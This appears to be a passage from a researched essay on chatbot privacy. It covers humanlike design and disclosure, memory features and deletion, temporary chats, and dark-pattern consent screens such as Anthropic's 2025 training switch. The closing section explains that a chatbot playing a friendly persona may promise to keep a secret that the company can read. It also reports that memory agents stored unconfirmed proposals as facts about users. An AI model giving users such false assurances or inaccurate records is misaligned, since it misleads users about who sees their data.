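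The most important finding for consent is that some participants, though only a few, assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their data. One of them expected ChatGPT's maker to train on conversations and thought someone might read them, but believed that the makers of a chatbot designed for empathy would make security a high priority. This participant inferred how data would be handled from the chatbot's manner and purpose, an inference that experiments on names and metaphors have seldom tested. These accounts show how a warm manner could mislead even someone who knows she is talking to software.

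Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed to act as friends or partners. They also found both explanations for why people confide in these systems, that they seem human and that they are only machines. One user was more careful with ChatGPT than with a companion because the companion "feels more like a person". Another found it easier to confide in Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". This second user seems to see no contradiction in calling the system both "she" and "just a bot".

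Chiu and Foote explain such remarks by distinguishing horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, from vertical privacy, which concerns companies and governments. The usual explanations for confiding in a companion, that it seems like a loyal friend or like a machine without opinions, are both about horizontal privacy. Either impression makes the user feel safe from gossip and embarrassment, but she learns nothing from it about the company. When she messages a human friend through an app, the friend and the company are separate, so she can trust one and not the other, but anything she tells a chatbot also goes to the company.

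Many of these users understood this. They trusted their companions but were skeptical of the companies or resigned to what they might do. Some gave false names, several withheld photos, and one suspected that the company would keep a copy of a deleted chat. Others were less clear about the difference between the companion and the company. The user who found it easy to confide in Replika saw "no risk at all" of its telling somebody. That is reasonable if the concern is gossip, but it overlooks who else can obtain the transcript. Several participants worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would know too much.

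### What donated conversations show

People may misremember or misreport what they tell chatbots, so Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, examined real conversations. They recruited 300 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, who requested copies of their data and donated them. The collection contains about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether each message contained personal data and whether each reply was humanlike, for instance because it used "I" or expressed sympathy. When people checked a sample, 79% of the personal-data labels were right.

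Users revealed personal data in 26% of turns where ChatGPT behaved in a humanlike way and in 20% of turns where it did not. Disclosure varied more with the role users gave it. More than 35% of turns contained personal data when users treated it as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an assistant or an advisor.

The disclosures may have prompted the humanlike replies rather than the other way round, and these figures fit either explanation equally well. Within a turn, the user writes first. If she mentions that her father has died and ChatGPT answers that it is sorry, the turn counts as both a disclosure and a humanlike reply, though the reply cannot have caused that disclosure. The subject of the conversation also affects how much people reveal. Role-play and mental health made up about two thirds of the companion conversations, and people can hardly discuss their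 mental health without revealing something about it.

The changes over time are more suggestive. Starting in mid-2024, the share of ChatGPT's replies with humanlike features rose from about 30% to about 60%, while users addressed it in a humanlike way about as often as before. Over roughly the same period, the share of participants who revealed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%. But OpenAI also introduced a more capable model with better voice features then, and people began to use ChatGPT for more subjects, including health. The logs cannot separate the effects of these changes. They do show that disclosure to chatbots is common and growing, which a laboratory experiment could not show.

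### When somebody is listening

An "AI" label may mislead users about privacy, even though discussions of humanlike design usually treat it as the honest correction to a misleading friendly persona. The label is accurate about who writes the replies, but users may take it to mean that no person reads or hears what they say. That is false wherever employees or contractors read chats or listen to recordings.

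King and colleagues describe Meta contractors who routinely saw identifying details in users' chats. A Meta user who chose the chatbot over a friend to avoid embarrassment may therefore have let a stranger read what she did not want the friend to hear. She could not have known this from the conversation, because the software wrote the replies and the reviewers worked out of sight.

A user who relies on the label "AI" may believe that the software does not think less of her, that no person is taking part in the conversation, and that no person will ever read it. The first belief is reasonable. The second is usually true of commercial chatbots but not of every experiment. In Khadpe and colleagues' study of metaphors, the "chatbot" was a team of customer-support workers. The third depends entirely on the company's practices, which the word "AI" does not describe. Lucas and colleagues' results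 suggest why it is easy to move from one belief to the next. Their participants relaxed when they thought no person was operating the virtual interviewer, although answers to a health screening are of little use unless someone eventually reads them.

Presenting a chatbot as a machine can therefore mislead people about their data as much as presenting it as a friend. Removing the chatbot's name, face and sympathetic phrases would not tell users whether people review their chats, and it might worsen the misunderstanding among those who confide because they think they are alone. The company would have to say who may read the chats to correct this, and a chatbot that promised confidentiality would contradict that notice.

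### What more disclosure means for consent

Even if further experiments proved that a warm manner makes people reveal more, those people would not necessarily have misunderstood anything. The user with diabetes might tell a sympathetic chatbot about her medication, her budget and her dislike of lentils because each detail improves the recipes. She might know that the company stores the conversation and that a reviewer could read it, and think the better recipes are worth it. Some of Chiu and Foote's participants reasoned this way and saw disclosure as a way to get better conversations and more support. In the DeepMind experiment, people whose chatbot remembered them did not regret what they had shared any more than the others did.

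How much someone reveals is equally poor evidence that she has understood. A cautious user who mentions a single symptom, assuming that only software will process it, has misunderstood where her data goes even though she revealed little. Informed consent depends on what people know when they disclose something, so an experiment on consent would have to measure both what participants disclose and what they know. It could then tell them the facts and see whether they want to withdraw anything they disclosed. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

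A manner that encourages disclosure can still matter for consent, because it changes how much harm a false belief about who reads the chats can do. Users typically accept the terms or choose a setting once, often before they know what they will use the chatbot for. If a user accepted human review while she was asking about recipes, that permission may also cover what she writes months later about her marriage or her grief. A false belief about who reads the chats would have done her little harm at the start, but after a year of increasingly personal conversations, it could affect much of what she would have wanted to keep private.

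## What chatbot "memory" stores and what users think it stores

A user who confides in a chatbot for a year may think of each conversation as separate, especially if she starts a new one for each subject. A memory feature connects them, and whether her consent to this is informed depends on what she thinks it stores and lets her delete.

### How a memory feature works

A language model produces each reply from the prompt, which is the text that the company's software gives it. Writing the reply changes nothing in the model, so the model keeps no record of its conversations. A chatbot's memory is a separate system that puts old information into new prompts.

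During or after a chat, software extracts details that may be useful later and records them as short statements. If a user mentions her diagnosis while asking for a week of dinners, the statement might be "User has type 2 diabetes". The software stores the statement outside the model, either as plain text or, as *Ghost of the past* (2024) explains, in "vectorized" form. A vector is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts about similar things have similar vectors.

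When the user sends a new message, the software retrieves stored statements that seem relevant. Vectors let it match a question about birthday cake with the note about diabetes, even though they share no words. It then adds these statements to the prompt beside the new message, and the model answers much as if the user had just mentioned her diabetes again. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for such context only when it is likely to improve a reply. ChatGPT may also use remembered details in web searches, for example by adding the user's diet to the query when she asks for a restaurant.

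One message can therefore end up in several places. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built an experimental assistant with one database for messages and another for the memories it extracts from them. To write a reply, the assistant sends the conversation and any relevant memories to Google's Gemini model. In a design like this, deleting something from one database does not automatically delete it from the other.

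ChatGPT's memory has changed twice since its launch in April 2024. At first, the model saved individual notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added an early version of a background process called "dreaming". The June 2026 version also revises what it has compiled. For example, a note about a trip to Singapore in July changes to the past tense after July.

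Unlike a friend's memory, a chatbot's is a written record that a company can search and copy. It can also contain things the user never said. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an audit of what two AI agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored after they proposed something and the user did not acknowledge it. Of the proposals they stored, the agents recorded between 86% and 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

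Memory differs from training, which adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. A memory entry affects replies to one user, and the company can delete it like any other record. If a user's diagnosis was in the training data, the weights contain no separate entry for it that the company could delete.

### Four ideas of what memory is

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means storing text and retrieving it for a prompt.) The interviews centered on ChatGPT, and the researchers found four mental models of its memory.

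Some participants thought that memory lasts only for one conversation. This is true of a chatbot without a memory feature, but a feature like ChatGPT's is designed to carry information between conversations. The mistake could lead people to reveal too much.

Others thought that ChatGPT remembers them by adding their conversations to its training data. Memory works without any training, but their worry was reasonable because companies do train on many users' chats through a separate process with its own setting. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) similarly feared that intimate details used in training might surface in other people's sessions.

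A third group described memory as active processing, and some were nearly right. One participant thought the system analyzes a conversation, extracts the important points and puts them in a separate "memory". Another thought it adds all the earlier text to each new question. That description resembles how a chatbot keeps track of a single conversation, but leaves out the selection that memory involves.

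The fourth "model" covered participants who said they had none. One did not know whether ChatGPT had a memory function, and another thought it meant uploading documents. Even an AI researcher had never used the memory function.

These interviews only weakly support the idea that the word "memory" misleads people by making them think of human memory. None of the four models describes ChatGPT as remembering the way a friend does, and the first contradicts what the word suggests. However, asking people how a system works encourages technical answers, and people can give one while still responding to the system socially. The participant who described memory as stacking text also thought a chatbot with memory would be "like someone who knows you" and would create a sense of closeness.

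The interviews also show that understanding how memory works is not enough for informed consent. The participant who described extraction almost correctly still doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database. Knowing more about how language models work would not have settled that question, because the answer depends on the company. With 18 young and mostly well-educated participants, the study cannot show how common these beliefs are.

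### What ChatGPT saved

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined actual memory entries in the records of 80 ChatGPT users. These users were among those who had donated their data to the collection that Karnam and colleagues used to study self-disclosure. They had obtained their records from OpenAI under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries for 65 of the 80.

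At the time, ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", which left a trace in the logs for each entry. The researchers searched the user message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found such a command in only 84 cases (4%), and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detected request.

A keyword search can miss requests like "from now on, call me Sam," where the user wants something to persist but uses none of the keywords. The example search terms Dash and colleagues give are also all in English, though 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But a later study that searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings got almost the same result, 95%, so the main finding is probably right.

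That result is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which stated then, and still states, that ChatGPT can save useful details without being asked. But another OpenAI help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. A user who read only that page would expect the list to contain what she had asked ChatGPT to remember, but ChatGPT saved nearly all the entries in these logs without being asked.

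Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label what the entries contained. They report that 28% contained personal data and 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. The special-category entries were spread across many people, so 54% of participants had at least one, and 35% had health information in memory. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

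When the researchers consulted OpenAI's memory page in January 2026, it said that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information unless asked. The current page no longer includes this statement. Some participants may have asked ChatGPT to save their health details, but there were so few requests to save anything that most probably had not.

About half of the entries (52%) described a user's state of mind. Nearly three quarters of these recorded "desires", which include ordinary preferences and goals, so much of the category is less intrusive than it sounds. But other entries recorded that a user had been lonely or was afraid of failing in a career decision. Many people would hesitate to tell a colleague these things, yet a list of legally sensitive categories might miss them.

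Most entries stayed close to what users had written. A model compared the entries with each user's whole history and classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some entries that seemed unsupported came from uploaded files that the model had not seen. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored a memory that the user liked Nirvana. Users would therefore be surprised mainly that ChatGPT had kept something they said.

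### Health information in memory

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used data from a different, larger group of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated about 179,000 ChatGPT conversations. A language model classified 21% of the conversations as containing personal health information. This figure may be too high, because the researchers had told the model to assume that anyone who mentions a symptom or a drug is describing themselves unless they say otherwise.

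The data also included 7,051 memory entries from 766 of these users. This is the study that found that 95% of entries were saved without a command from the user. The researchers also tested ChatGPT themselves and found that it did not always show the "memory updated" notice when it saved something, so a user who relied on the notice would not know about everything it had stored.

Zaman and Hoque give two figures for the share of memory entries containing health information, and the two cannot both be right. By category, 41% of entries contain some. But 82% of entries received the lowest risk score, which on the researchers' scale means the text has no personal health information. That leaves at most 18%. The higher figure relies on counting entries classified as giving a person's age, gender or occupation as background to a health question. Without those, 1,094 entries remain, or about 16%,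 which is a safer estimate than the 41% the researchers emphasize.

The researchers argue that memory records passing complaints as lasting traits in a user's profile. In one of their examples, whose details they altered for privacy, ChatGPT recorded that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough", without noting when the cough began or whether it had gone. However, the totals do not show that the most sensitive material is overrepresented in memory. The same share of conversations and memory entries, 3.6%, received one of the two highest risk scores. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

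Both studies examined the older saved memories. The newer system may correct some outdated notes, but it depends less on users' requests and is harder to study. Zaman and Hoque report that the summary had become the default by September 2026 and that, as far as they know, the data users can export no longer includes memory entries. If so, researchers can no longer use donated data to check what ChatGPT stores.

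### What "forget" and "delete" do

When someone tells a friend to "forget I said that", both understand it as a request not to bring the subject up again, since the friend cannot erase the memory. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option works in roughly the same way. It makes ChatGPT refer to a subject less often but leaves the original information in place. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as a person may predict this correctly, while one who thinks of it as a computer may expect "forget" to erase the data.

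The table shows what several actions do in a personal ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's memory page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | Effect on memory | Effect on the visible chat history | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory or asks ChatGPT to forget it | ChatGPT stops using that entry | None | The original chat, and a log of the deleted entry for up to 30 days |
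| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less often | None | The original chat or other source |
| Deletes a chat | A separate memory saved from it can remain | The chat disappears at once | The chat for up to 30 days, or longer if OpenAI has de-identified it or needs it for security or legal reasons |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats goes within 30 days, but saved memories stay | None | The original chats |
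| Uses a temporary chat | Creates no memories, but can use existing ones | The chat does not appear | A copy for up to 30 days |

Suppose the user with diabetes told ChatGPT about her diagnosis in March, and ChatGPT saved it as a memory. In June she finds the entry in her settings and deletes it. ChatGPT stops using the entry, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. The March conversation stays in her history, and if "Reference chat history" is on, ChatGPT can still draw on that conversation and may suggest another low-sugar recipe. She could reasonably conclude that the delete button had failed, although it did what OpenAI says it does.

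To remove the diagnosis completely, she has to delete both the memory and the March chat, then check everywhere else it might appear. OpenAI's list includes the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. If she has connected her email, a message from her clinic could be another source. Any later chat in which she or ChatGPT mentioned diabetes while discussing a recipe is also a record of the diagnosis. Turning memory off would not be enough, since ChatGPT may create new memories from her remaining chats if she turns it on again.

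OpenAI's documentation is less clear about backups. Its retention page mentions them only for files in corporate accounts, which may stay in backups for up to 30 more days. OpenAI promises to delete personal chats from its "systems" within 30 days, subject to the exceptions in the table, but the page doesn't specify whether this includes backups.

The page also does not say what happens to a model if the user deletes a chat that OpenAI has already trained it on. Deleting a chat does not reverse training, so none of the steps above would undo any training on the user's March chat that took place before June.

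Users' doubts about deletion are therefore understandable. Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 Americans who had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 examples. Some had deleted information or asked the chatbot to forget it, and still wondered whether it was "truly gone". Some had not thought about storage when they wrote, and others had revealed more than they intended while upset, short of sleep or drunk. The researchers recruited only people with such regrets, so the survey cannot show how common these regrets are. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research by Malki and colleagues in which many participants misunderstood what deleting data or opting out of training would do.

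### What "temporary" and "incognito" promise

Temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini and incognito chats in Claude keep a conversation from adding to memory. As Xu and colleagues point out, users have to choose these modes when they start a conversation, so the modes cannot help someone who realizes halfway through that she has said too much.

"Temporary" accurately describes how long the user can access the conversation. If she leaves without saving it, she cannot reopen it from her history, although OpenAI may still have a copy. If she uses a custom chatbot that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data longer and use it for other purposes. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and memory and model training can use it if those settings are on.

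The name "temporary chat" may also lead a user to expect that the chat starts without any knowledge of her, but ChatGPT can use her existing memories unless she selects "Unpersonalized" before her first message. Notebookcheck reported this choice as new in late August 2026, so anyone who learned how the mode worked before then would need to relearn it. Even an unpersonalized chat can use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk cases.

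"Incognito" implies more, because it means that other people do not know who you are. A signed-in user is not incognito to the company that runs the chatbot. The name comes from web browsers. Google's Chrome uses it for a private browsing mode that does not save visited pages in the browser's history. Researchers have measured people's expectations of that mode far more thoroughly than their expectations of its chatbot equivalents.

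Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations of private browsing, then asked them what would happen in 20 situations. Twelve of the explanations came from the desktop and mobile versions of six popular browsers, and one was a control. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested. Many people believed that private browsing would hide their location, protect them from viruses or stop websites and internet providers from tracking them. More than half thought Google would not save their searches even if they were signed in to a Google account.

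Habib, Colnago and colleagues (2018) combined a survey with browsing records from more than 450 people for *Away From Prying Eyes*. They concluded that private browsing addressed people's concerns about others using the same computer, but that people overestimated how well it protected them from online tracking and targeted advertising.

Chiu and Foote found a difference between horizontal privacy (from other people) and vertical privacy (from companies) among users of AI companions. A private mode hides things from a partner who borrows the laptop, and people assume it hides them from companies too. A temporary or incognito chat could easily lead to the same mistake, since it keeps the conversation out of the visible history while the company still receives every message.

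The comparison has limits. Wu and colleagues varied the explanations but not the name, so their experiment cannot show how much of the misunderstanding came from the word "private". Chatbot companies can also promise more than browser makers can. A browser has little control over what a website does with data from a visit, whereas OpenAI runs the service that receives the chat and can commit to not training on it. A user who does not save a temporary chat is right to expect that it will stay out of training, but wrong to expect that OpenAI keeps no copy. A chatbot version of the 20-situation test could easily include a question about retained copies.

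## How consent screens and default settings steer the choice

Temporary chats help only users who think to open them. For everyone else, what the company may do with a conversation depends on the default settings and on the consent screens they closed to start chatting. The design of those screens can affect what users agree to, even when the information on them stays the same.

A dark pattern is a design that steers or misleads users into choices they would not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, limit the term to cases where the designer does this knowingly. Outsiders can seldom prove what a designer knew, but they can measure how a design affects people's choices.

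### How a screen can favor one answer

The simplest technique is the default, the answer that applies if the user changes nothing. A company can also make one button prominent and the other faint, or bundle several purposes under one control. According to Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, OpenAI bundled ChatGPT's chat history with its training control until April 2024, so users could not set the two separately.

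A company can make refusing harder by putting the option behind extra steps. In 2025, as Mireshghallah and Li describe, Gemini users who wanted to opt out had to go to a general Google activity page and find the Gemini controls among those for dozens of other services. A company can also keep prompting users who refuse, since it needs them to accept only once.

Friendly wording presents agreement as kind or helpful. In 2025, King and colleagues recorded that OpenAI labeled its training setting "Improve the model for everyone". All these techniques work on an ordinary settings page, though a chatbot can also apply pressure in conversation.

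### What the experiments measured

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged nobody and explained the deception afterwards. In slides on the experiment, Strahilevitz (2022) gives acceptance rates of 11% without dark patterns, 26% with mild ones and 42% with aggressive ones. Some people in the aggressive group quit before the end, and counting them as refusals lowers that group's rate to 37%, still more than three times the rate without dark patterns.

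Those figures show how much a determined designer can achieve, but they concern a purchase, and each version combined several techniques. Studies of cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, are closer to consent for data use and test the techniques separately. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the notice on a German e-commerce site from November 2018 to March 2019 and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited.

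The newest of these studies, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), also used a browser extension. Its American participants first visited sites the researchers assigned, then browsed as usual for a week.

| Change to the screen | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | Utz and colleagues | About 30% of mobile and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything, against fewer than 0.1% with empty boxes |
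| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points |
| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Rejections fell by 17.8% on assigned sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing |
| "Accept" highlighted, with no "Decline" button | Utz and colleagues | Acceptance rose from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop |
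| Other options grayed out | Farronato and colleagues | Acceptance rose by less than 2% |
| "Accept all" placed first | Farronato and colleagues | Acceptance rose by up to 3.8% |
| Purposes or recipients listed on the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Acceptance fell by 8 to 20 percentage points |

Ticking the boxes in advance made the largest difference. Among visitors to the German site who made a decision on a notice listing categories of cookies, 84% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.2% when they were empty. The site showed the versions in rotation, so the two groups probably had similar preferences, and at least one of the figures must be a poor measure of them. Records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to websites, show a similar gap across about 2,000 sites (99% versus 6%), though those sites did not adopt their designs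 at random.

Hiding the option to refuse works because people rarely look for it. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page. Some participants felt that the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second page. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, so the average person would probably do no better. The newer study by Farronato and colleagues confirms the direction of the effect, but it measured the fall in rejections, not the rise in acceptances, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable.

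The studies' findings differ more on color. On the German site, the alternative to a highlighted "Accept" button was a plain text link, and visitors could ignore the notice. Highlighting may have worked there partly by making people notice there was something to click.

Listing purposes or recipients made people more cautious, but hardly anyone used the list to choose among them. Only 17 of the 1,280 answers Nouwens and colleagues collected gave consent to a particular selection. People may have treated a long list as a reason to refuse everything. This complicates the idea that consent should be specific, because most users offered separate choices still gave one answer to all of them.

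Dark patterns can sway even people who are trying to protect their data, so indifference to cookies may not fully explain these people's choices. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment by Matthew Kugler, Lior Strahilevitz and colleagues in which more than 1,700 people made six privacy choices while signing up for a mock streaming service. The researchers told half of them to pick the most protective settings throughout. Dark patterns still led many in this group to give up data, and repeated prompts were effective even without the other techniques.

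A default can also affect what people think their data is worth. In an experiment in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, people valued their Facebook data 22% lower under an opt-out default than under an opt-in one. Some may have taken the default as a sign that sharing is normal. If so, asking users later whether they mind a setting does not reliably show whether they would have chosen it.

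In the study by Farronato and colleagues, closing the cookie banner without making a choice was the second most common response during ordinary browsing, after accepting all cookies. Just over half of participants (52.2%) believed that closing the banner rejected cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

### How chatbot companies ask for training data

Unlike a cookie banner, which at least presents a choice, ChatGPT's training setting is on by default, and a user who never opens the settings page may never think about it. King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to train on chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

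King and colleagues argue that "Improve the model for everyone" appeals to users' guilt, since refusing sounds like letting other people down. Microsoft similarly told users that more diverse conversations would help its models serve more languages and regions. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* states that the company uses the data only "to make Claude better for everyone".

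These statements may all be true, but they describe the benefit the company hopes for and leave out what happens to users' data to produce it. At OpenAI, for instance, the training setting also affects whether employees may read a user's chats to improve the models. A user who reads only "Improve the model for everyone" would not learn that anyone might read her messages.

Even a user who finds the setting and turns it off can reverse her decision by accident. Mireshghallah and Li point out that OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates one reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if she has opted out. They found a similar rule at Anthropic. If the user with diabetes opts out and then gives a thumbs down to a recipe full of honey, she means that the recipe is bad for her, but she also gives the company permission to use the conversation in which she described her diagnosis.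 Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2025, it keeps such feedback for five years.

Companies use stricter rules for some customers, as OpenAI does for businesses. King and colleagues object that this gives businesses more privacy than the public gets. When they examined the policies, Google trained on teenagers' Gemini chats only with an opt-in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. These exceptions show that opt-in is technically practical, but not that it would give companies enough data.

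### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

When Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out, it had to present the choice to people who were already using its product. On August 28, 2025, it began showing users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans a window about its new consumer terms. The change also covered its programming tool, Claude Code, when people used it through those plans, but not business, government or education customers.

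Anthropic's consent window had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button and a small switch for training, already on. The text beside the switch began "You can help". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticized the design for encouraging quick, unthinking acceptance.

According to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, a user had to turn the switch off and then press "Accept" to refuse training. Users pressed the same button whether they agreed to training or refused it, and pressing it also accepted the new terms, which they had to do to keep using Claude. Anthropic could not tell from a record of a user pressing "Accept" with the switch on whether that user wanted to contribute their chats or never noticed the switch.

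The switch also controlled how long Anthropic kept chats, which was up to five years if the user left it on and 30 days if she turned it off. This applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed. A user could not choose in advance to contribute to training and have her chats deleted within a month. She could delete individual chats, but this would also keep them out of future training.

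Anthropic gave its users more warning than ChatGPT's users had. It announced the change, gave people several weeks to respond, and required an answer from anyone who wanted to continue after the deadline. However, the consent screen had an answer already selected. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* found the same preset for new users at signup.

The Decoder also argued that the design failed to meet European standards for consent, under which a pre-ticked box does not count. That rule applies only if a company relies on consent. Wheeler notes that the update referred to Anthropic's "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. If that is its legal ground for training on chats, the preset switch alone does not make the training unlawful in Europe, but leaving it on is not consent either, as with Google's use of Gemini chats there.

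Anthropic said it wanted the data mainly to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and to help its safety systems detect scams and abuse more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. It said longer retention would support both aims. It also said that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data and does not sell users' data.

The safety reason is harder to assess than it looks, because Anthropic does not need this permission for the most obviously relevant chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safety models whatever the user has chosen. The preset therefore mainly adds unflagged conversations, which can still be useful for safety. A detector trained only on suspicious chats would have few examples showing that a question about insulin doses is usually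 innocent, and it would miss forms of abuse that the current detector does not catch.

### The default and the humanlike wording

"You can help improve Claude" is also a small piece of humanlike framing. It presents the choice as a favor to a named product, when the user is deciding whether a company may keep and use her messages. This sentence and the preset switch work in different ways, and a company could remove either one, though criticism of the window tends to treat them as a single trick. The preset determines the outcome for a user who does nothing, whatever she believes, while the sentence can affect only someone who reads it.

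Anthropic has changed the wording in its settings. Tom's Guide recorded the label as "Help improve Claude", but by August 2026 it was "Help Improve our AI models", according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. The new label drops the humanlike name but still presents the choice as helping. If Anthropic published the share of users who opted out under each label, outsiders would have a first rough measure of how much the name affects the choice.

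None of the experiments described here tested a default together with a humanlike frame. Utz and colleagues varied the wording, using "cookies" in some notices and "your data" in others, and found only a slight difference in how many people made a choice. But these notices had empty boxes, and at most 1.4% of visitors allowed anything, so even persuasive wording would have had little room to show an effect. Farronato and colleagues left out persuasive language because testing it properly would have required more versions than they had participants for.

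An experiment could show people the same screen with the switch on or off by default and with the label "Help improve Claude" or "Help improve our AI models". A third label, such as "Let Anthropic train on your chats and keep them for five years", would test the effect of stating the data use plainly. The researchers would need to count who agreed and ask participants what they thought they had agreed to.

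My guess at the results would be worth little, but the existing evidence does suggest where to look.

Defaults strongly affect how many people agree to personalization, so a label could add little when personalization is already on. The label may matter more when personalization is off by default, since users then need a reason to turn it on. The label could also change what users believe without changing how many agree, and a company that looked only at its opt-out rate would miss that effect.

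### The case for an opt-out default

The practical argument for opt-out is that few people change a default setting, even when they would not object to the alternative. On the German site, only 1% to 4% of visitors allowed any third-party service when they had to tick the boxes themselves. A chatbot company with a similar opt-in rate would lose nearly all its training data from consumers, including data that could make its models safer for everyone. Each user also has little reason to opt in, because her own chats make almost no difference to the model and she will benefit from its improvement anyway.

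Companies can also argue that the few people who opt in may be unusual, so a model trained on their chats would serve others less well. An opt-out default brings in more people, but not necessarily a more representative group. In the experiment on Facebook data, some of the groups most influenced by defaults and other framing also valued their privacy less. A default that mainly adds people who were already fairly willing to share could leave the users who value privacy most as underrepresented as before.

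Farronato and colleagues make a different argument, that a default of acceptance saves users trouble if most would accept anyway. With a neutral banner, 65% of their participants accepted all cookies on assigned sites and 61% did in ordinary browsing. The researchers estimated that, among rules requiring a choice on every site, the best for consumers was a banner that showed all options clearly and treated closing it as acceptance. They put the gain over current American practice at $0.60 per user per week. A single choice in the browser added another $3.70 because it spared people the repeated questions.

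This supports opt-out only where people can easily see how to refuse, and it may not apply to chatbots. A cookie can record that a woman visited a page about diabetes, but a chat can contain her diagnosis, her fears about it and her mother's medical history. The estimate also leaves out effects on other people, such as the mother. And the fact that 60% of users accept cookies doesn't mean that 60% would agree to training on their chats.

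King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require opt-in consent for training on users' chats. The strongest reason is that a willing user who is left out by default can opt in later, but an unwilling user who is included cannot get her chats out of a model already trained on them. Opt-in also makes the company, which knows how it uses the data, responsible for explaining that use.

A company can require an answer without presetting yes or no, and the cookie studies suggest that many people would still agree. On the German site, more visitors accepted cookies when "Accept" and "Decline" were equally prominent than when the notice offered only an unhighlighted "Accept". Anthropic already required an answer from its existing users in 2025, so it could have offered them two equal buttons instead of the switch.

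## What chatbots say about themselves and about privacy

A user who clicked through a consent screen without reading it can still ask the chatbot who will see her messages. She will get a clear, polite answer, and she may trust it more than a privacy policy because it responds to her question. But the chatbot usually has no better access to the facts than she does.

### Why a chatbot's account of its data handling is unreliable

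A language model answers a question about privacy the same way it answers any other question, by generating text that fits its training and its prompt. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, names several influences on that text, including the training data, the user's own messages and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. None of these is a record of what the company did with a message.

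Training data goes out of date. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it extended the retention period for some chats from 30 days to five years, and a model trained before the change could still have given the old figure. Some practices also aren't described in any public document. King and colleagues could not tell from the policies they read whether certain developers removed sensitive details from chats before training on them, so a model could not have learned this from those policies either.

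The system prompt can give a chatbot accurate, current information about data, but it can also give it a character to play. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) explains that developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages. If the prompt describes a devoted friend and the user asks this friend to keep a secret, the reply that best fits the character is a promise to keep it, even if nobody at the company told the chatbot to lie.

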